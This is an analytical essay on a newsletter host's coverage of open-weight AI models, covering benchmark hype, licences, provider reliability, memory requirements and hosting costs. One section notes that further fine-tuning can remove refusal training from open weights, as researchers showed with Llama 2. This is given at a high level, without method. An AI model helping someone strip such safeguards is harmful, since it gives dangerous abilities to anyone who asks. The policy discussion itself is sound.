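In September 2024 a fine-tune called Reflection 70B embarrassed Volkov. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, and Sahil Chaudhary of the data company Glaive said they had trained Llama 3.1 70B to draft an answer, look for mistakes and correct them before replying. ThursdAI's *Reflection 70B beats Claude 3.5, Anthropic Enterprise 500K context* called them "friends of the pod" and the model "BANANAs". The announcement came too late for the live show, so Volkov edited it into the recording, sent the newsletter and left for his holiday.

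Volkov acknowledged that the comparison was between "different types of apples", because Reflection's scores included its self-checking while the rival models had answered without any. The score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, should have worried him more. Some of the test's reference answers are wrong, so a model that solves every problem correctly will lose a few marks. He had also discussed contamination of this test on the show four months earlier.

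According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations*, the first failed attempts to reproduce the results came the day after Volkov's issue. VentureBeat had accepted Shumer's figures too. Volkov corrected the record the next week in ThursdAI's *OpenAI's 🍓 is called 01 and is HERE*, writing that the claims were "proven false" and that Shumer had not answered his invitation to come on the show. He also addressed his own part in the hype, explaining that he can't test everything, so he often relies on the reputation of his sources, and "this time this approach failed me". Chaudhary later published a post-mortem attributing the inflated mathematics scores to a bug in the testing code.

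Outsiders caught the problem in days because they could download and run the model. If Shumer had offered only a hosted version, the argument would have lasted much longer. Although Volkov misjudged Reflection, the episode supports his case for access quite well.

Volkov took a few weeks to apply the lesson. On 19 September he headlined another claim by friends, that Nous's new reasoning service, Forge, was "beating o1" at competition mathematics. In the text he specified o1-preview, the weaker version that OpenAI had released. By 17 October, when Nvidia advertised a Llama fine-tune as better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, he was asking readers "remember Reflection?" Tahiraj ran his own tests and found the model good but not better than the leading models.

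### What outsiders still can't change

People who fine-tune a model inherit its licence and any gaps in what its developer disclosed. The OSAI Index assesses how open AI models are, and one of its criteria is whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, including its data and training code. Its entry for DeepHermes, a Nous model made from Llama 3.1 8B, lists Meta's Llama licence, which isn't an approved open-source licence. Nous can't grant rights that Meta kept, however openly it releases its own work.

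Volkov has covered releases that include more than a model's weights. In November 2024 he interviewed Nathan Lambert about Tulu 3, a set of Llama fine-tunes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute published its data, code and a 73-page paper, along with a new training method that rewards a model only when a program can confirm its answer, as with a mathematics problem. Anyone could repeat the fine-tuning, though only Meta could repeat the original Llama training. For OLMoE, a small model it had trained from scratch, the institute released the code, logs and 255 snapshots taken during training. Volkov called the logs, which came from his employer's software, "maybe the best part".

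### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Open weights are easy to modify, which is also the main objection to them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so further training can weaken or remove it. Researchers demonstrated this on Llama 2 within months of its release. A closed lab that discovers a problem can patch its model, add filters or ban the user, while an open-weight developer can publish a safer version but can't make people switch to it.

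Withdrawing an open-weight model doesn't remove it from circulation, as Microsoft found in April 2024. One of its teams released WizardLM-2, a fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, and withdrew it within a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Volkov wrote in his title that week that WizardLM "gives and takes away", but people had already downloaded copies, and they put them back online.

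Defenders answer that open weights should be judged by the harm they add to what people can already do with search engines or by tricking closed models into misbehaving. They also argue that refusals get in the way of novelists and security researchers as well as criminals, and that outsiders need the weights to study how models work. In December 2024 Volkov listed one tool for such study, Goodfire's Ember, which lets users examine and adjust the inside of a Llama model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in July 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks.

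That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as open models improve. If they trail closed models by about four months, an ability that a closed lab restricts may be available in a downloadable model about four months later, without the safeguards. Volkov can't celebrate open models for nearly matching the best closed ones and also assume that they add little danger.

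He has occasionally seen merit in the objection. In October 2024, after watching Meta's video model Movie Gen put a real person into an invented scene, he wrote, "I get why they are afraid of releasing this in open weights". A week later he wrote that a downloadable voice-cloning model raised "all sorts of ethical questions", then added "(and exciting possibilities!)". The same week's newsletter included a call for "more imagination and less doomerism". When Microsoft withheld the base version of its Phi-4 model in January 2025, he put its reason, "safety issues", in quotation marks and did not discuss it further.

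California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harm. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published by Understanding AI, quoted critics who feared that the liability would stop companies like Meta from releasing weights, which would hurt startups that can't afford to train their own models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told a sceptical audience of founders that he supported open source. A California Assembly analysis said that the bill covered only models whose training used computing power that cost more than $100 million, and that developers would need a way to shut down only the copies they controlled.

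This should have reassured Nous and the hobbyists who merge models, none of whom spend anything like $100 million. Meta had less reason to be reassured, because it would have kept some responsibility for strangers' cheap fine-tunes of its models, and the hobbyists depend on companies like Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discuss in light of the veto in *Scaling Laws*. Volkov's topic lists for 5, 19 and 26 September 2024, when SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision, don't mention the bill.

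He said more in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan, a 25-page document that made 90 proposals and explicitly supported open-weight models. Volkov wrote that he had "railed against past moratorium fears" on the show, probably meaning calls to pause AI development, and called the plan's support for innovation "a huge relief". His summary covered deregulation, data centres, training for workers and money for startups, but left out the plan's proposal that the government test the most capable models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Volkov doesn't answer the misuse objection in his notes, and he has never explained what should happen if a model that anyone can download turns out to be dangerous.

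## Local use and independence from providers

Downloaded weights are permanent, which worries people concerned about misuse but reassures people who depend on a model. Volkov's third argument for open weights is about this dependence, and he tends to combine three claims: a model can run on your own computer, it keeps your data private, and no company can change it or take it away. A model can easily meet one of these without the others. For example, a model running on a laptop still sends the user's queries to a search company when it searches the web. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server controls the version, but their prompts leave their computer.

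### "At the mercy of the provider"

Volkov made the claim about control most clearly on 4 September 2025, after Anthropic admitted that the quality of Claude Opus had dropped. Users had already complained for days that the model felt "dumber". "Honestly, this is not okay," Volkov wrote, because developers relied on the model for their work and it had changed without warning. He added that with closed models, "You're at the mercy of the provider". He thought the episode was a strong argument for self-hosted open models, because users control them and can count on them to stay the same.

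Anthropic blamed the worse answers from Opus 4.1 on a change to its inference stack, the software that runs the model and delivers its answers. Its statement, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), says the problem affected some requests for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. Anthropic then reversed the change. Volkov guessed that this was an honest mistake in pursuit of efficiency. The notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) does mention that Anthropic often changes its systems to make them more efficient.

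The trouble was wider than Volkov knew. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, adds a bug that affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for a month from 5 August. The company later published a full account, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the faults:

- A routing error, connected with the length of the context window, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.
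- A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some of the output. This was the fault that Volkov wrote about.
- A bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, upset the step that shortlists the most probable next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit".

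None of these faults changed Claude's weights, so the episode is weaker evidence for open weights than Volkov made it out to be. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can also misroute requests or botch an update. Running the model yourself protects you because you decide when the software changes and can go back to the old version if the answers get worse.

A second run of complaints, in spring 2026, fits his argument better because some of the changes behind it were deliberate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its coding agent and related products. On 4 March the company cut the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. It restored the old setting five weeks later and called the cut "the wrong tradeoff". Meanwhile a bug made the agent keep discarding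 its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to write briefly then lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models through the API, because all three were in the products built around the models.

Losing a model is worse than getting a bad update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it abruptly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after users protested. Volkov covered this mainly as a change to ChatGPT's model menu. He took the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 much more seriously. The US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including its own staff. In ThursdAI's *Fable Got Banned, Open Source Delivered*, Volkov asked readers to imagine building a company on a model that a foreign government could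 "switch off with one letter". His co-host Wolfram Ravenwolf called it a wake-up call about sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to run AI without another country's permission.

Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, but a business can lose many customers in under three weeks. In his notes, Volkov suggested two MIT-licensed models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code, to fill "a Fable shaped hole in our hearts". Neither was as good as Fable 5, but a government order could only have stopped companies from selling access to them. People who had downloaded the files would have kept them.

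### How much memory a model needs

To get this protection in full, people need a computer that can hold the model. The memory that the weights take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release weights at 16 bits each, and quantization makes the file smaller by rounding them to fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a 4-bit quantization program picks a step size for each small group of weights and stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −8 to 7. If the step is 0.1, the program stores a weight of 0.33 as 3, which the computer later reads back as 0.3. Most weights end up slightly wrong, but a large model usually still works well.

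| | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters (smaller Llama 3) | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion parameters (larger Llama 3) | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters (Kimi K2) | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

Real files are bigger, because they include the step sizes and usually keep some sensitive weights at higher precision. *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, from the model-compression startup PrismML, gives 18 GB for a good 4-bit build of a model with 27 billion parameters, while the formula gives 13.5 GB. At PrismML's ratio, the larger Llama 3 would need about 47 GB, plus almost 3 GB to keep track of a conversation that fills its 8,000-token window.

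In April 2024, when Llama 3 was near the top of the Arena, Volkov marvelled that people could run such a highly ranked model "on most current consumer hardware". The highly ranked version had 70 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits, it didn't fit on most laptops at the time, which had 8 or 16 GB of memory, or on the best graphics card for gamers, which had 24 GB. Enthusiasts ran it on expensive Macs or on PCs with two of those cards. His description fits the 8-billion-parameter version, which ran on almost any recent laptop but ranked lower.

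### Small models, from Phi-3 to a phone

Volkov's claim in the same issue that Microsoft's Phi-3 could run on most Macs was better supported. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits. He found its benchmark scores good to an "eyebrow raising degree", which sounds like admiration with some suspicion.

By July 2025, small models could do more demanding work. Volkov reported that Alibaba's programming model Qwen3-Coder-Flash ran at almost 80 tokens a second on a MacBook, much faster than anyone reads. It is a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The computer has to read the active weights from memory for every token, which usually limits the speed. At 4 bits each, 3 billion weights take up 1.5 GB, so 80 tokens a second requires reading 120 GB a second, which a good MacBook can do. A dense model of the same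 total size would require reading 15 GB per token and would run at only about eight tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts design, which Kimi K2 also uses, therefore suits laptops too, provided that the whole model fits in memory.

Running a model locally does not always keep a user's data private, as Jan-v1, released in August 2025, shows. Menlo Research made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to look up answers online. Volkov said it beat Perplexity Pro, a paid search assistant, on a test of short factual questions, and called it a "completely local perplexity clone". But he also explained that users had to connect it to an outside search service such as Exa, Serper or Tavily. The model runs on the user's laptop, but the search queries, which may be the most revealing part, go to another company. In the episode's chapter list, "Offline AI and Privacy" lasts 38 seconds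 and is followed by a discussion of web retrieval.

Volkov's title for 16 July 2026 included "a 27B model on a phone", referring to Bonsai 27B, a Qwen model that PrismML had compressed from 54 GB to 3.9 GB. Each weight is either +1 or −1, and each group of weights shares a 16-bit multiplier, which brings the average to 1.125 bits per weight. The model has to be that small because an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use only about 6 GB.

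Such heavy compression costs the model some ability, and much more on some tasks than on others. These are PrismML's own scores:

| | Original Qwen model | Phone version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| Understanding images | 72.6 | 59.6 |

PrismML writes that tool use "stays within a few points of full precision". That is roughly true of its larger version for laptops, which scored 74.0, but the phone version lost 14 points. Assistants that book appointments or search files on a phone depend on tool use. The phone version is also slow, at about 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to PrismML's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*. If it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits about three minutes. The title was accurate, but most phones can't run the model. The app for running it on iPhones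 requires a 17 Pro or Pro Max, according to dsebastien's *Bonsai 27B*.

People who run a model themselves still give up a good deal of quality. Mozilla estimates that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on a leading index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it.

### Kimi K2, at home or rented

Moonshot's Kimi K2 complicates Volkov's argument for running models locally, because it was good enough to replace a closed model but far too big for most people to run. Without reasoning at length first, it scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in existing software. All-Hands AI, a company that makes coding agents, independently measured 65.4%, according to Smol AI's *a quiet day*.

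Volkov called K2 "Sonnet at home", after Anthropic's mid-sized model, for anyone with the hardware to run it, which almost nobody had. At 4 bits the weights take up 500 GB, and the largest Mac Apple sold in 2025 had 512 GB of memory, which leaves hardly any room for anything else. Getting fast answers from K2 requires a server full of data-centre chips.

Later in the same issue, Volkov asked what readers should do if they couldn't run trillion-parameter models "willy nilly". He pointed them to his employer's new hosting service, which had K2 running within three days of the model's release. New users got $2 of free credit, enough for about 500,000 tokens. The offer was sensible, but the model would run in CoreWeave's data centre rather than at home.

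### What survives when someone else runs the model

People who rent an open-weight model can move to another host if theirs raises its price or drops the model, often with small changes to their software. Groq, which makes its own AI chips, also ran K2. Smol AI reported that a demonstration there reached 200 tokens a second, compared with about 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.

This freedom depends on the weights being released. Moonshot paused subscriptions to Kimi K3 within 48 hours of launch because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand, according to West Virginia University (2026). Moonshot didn't release the weights until 27 July, so customers it turned away in mid-July couldn't simply switch to another host for K3.

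The developer can't alter weights it has already released, so customers also keep a fixed version of the model, but a host can still quantize the weights to save money or introduce bugs like those that affected Claude. Volkov advertised that Weights & Biases ran the Qwen models "at full precision", which suggests that some hosts don't. A customer who suspects a problem can send the same prompts to another host. They can also rent a server and run the original weights as a check, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude.

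Price is where hosted open models do best. Volkov gave these prices in dollars per million tokens in July and August 2025:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, hosted by his employer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, hosted by his employer | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus | 15.00 | 75.00 |

His favourite example was a benchmark run by Ravenwolf, which cost 22 cents with the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B and would have cost an estimated $150 with Claude Opus. "That's not a typo," Volkov wrote. The estimate is believable, since 22 cents buys 2.2 million tokens at Qwen's price, and the same number would cost about $150 at Opus's prices if nine-tenths of them were output. But Opus was unusually expensive. The same tokens would have cost about $20 with GPT-5, which came out a week later. Qwen would still have been about 90 times cheaper, though another model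 might use more or fewer tokens for the same job. Volkov also didn't say how well Opus would have scored.

Open-weight developers can raise their prices too. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first such rise for an open model. But DeepSeek's customers can look for another host, which OpenAI's customers can't do with GPT-5.

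When a hosting company runs an open model, its computers have to process the customer's prompts, so the customer must rely on a contract and on the host's security for privacy, as with a closed model. Closed providers may even be the easier choice, because they come with security certification, support for American health-privacy rules and an option not to retain data, according to Mozilla. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, almost as many as the 27% who named the cost of computing. A law firm that wants to keep its clients' documents in the building has to run the model there too, and few law firms have a computer powerful enough to run Kimi K2.
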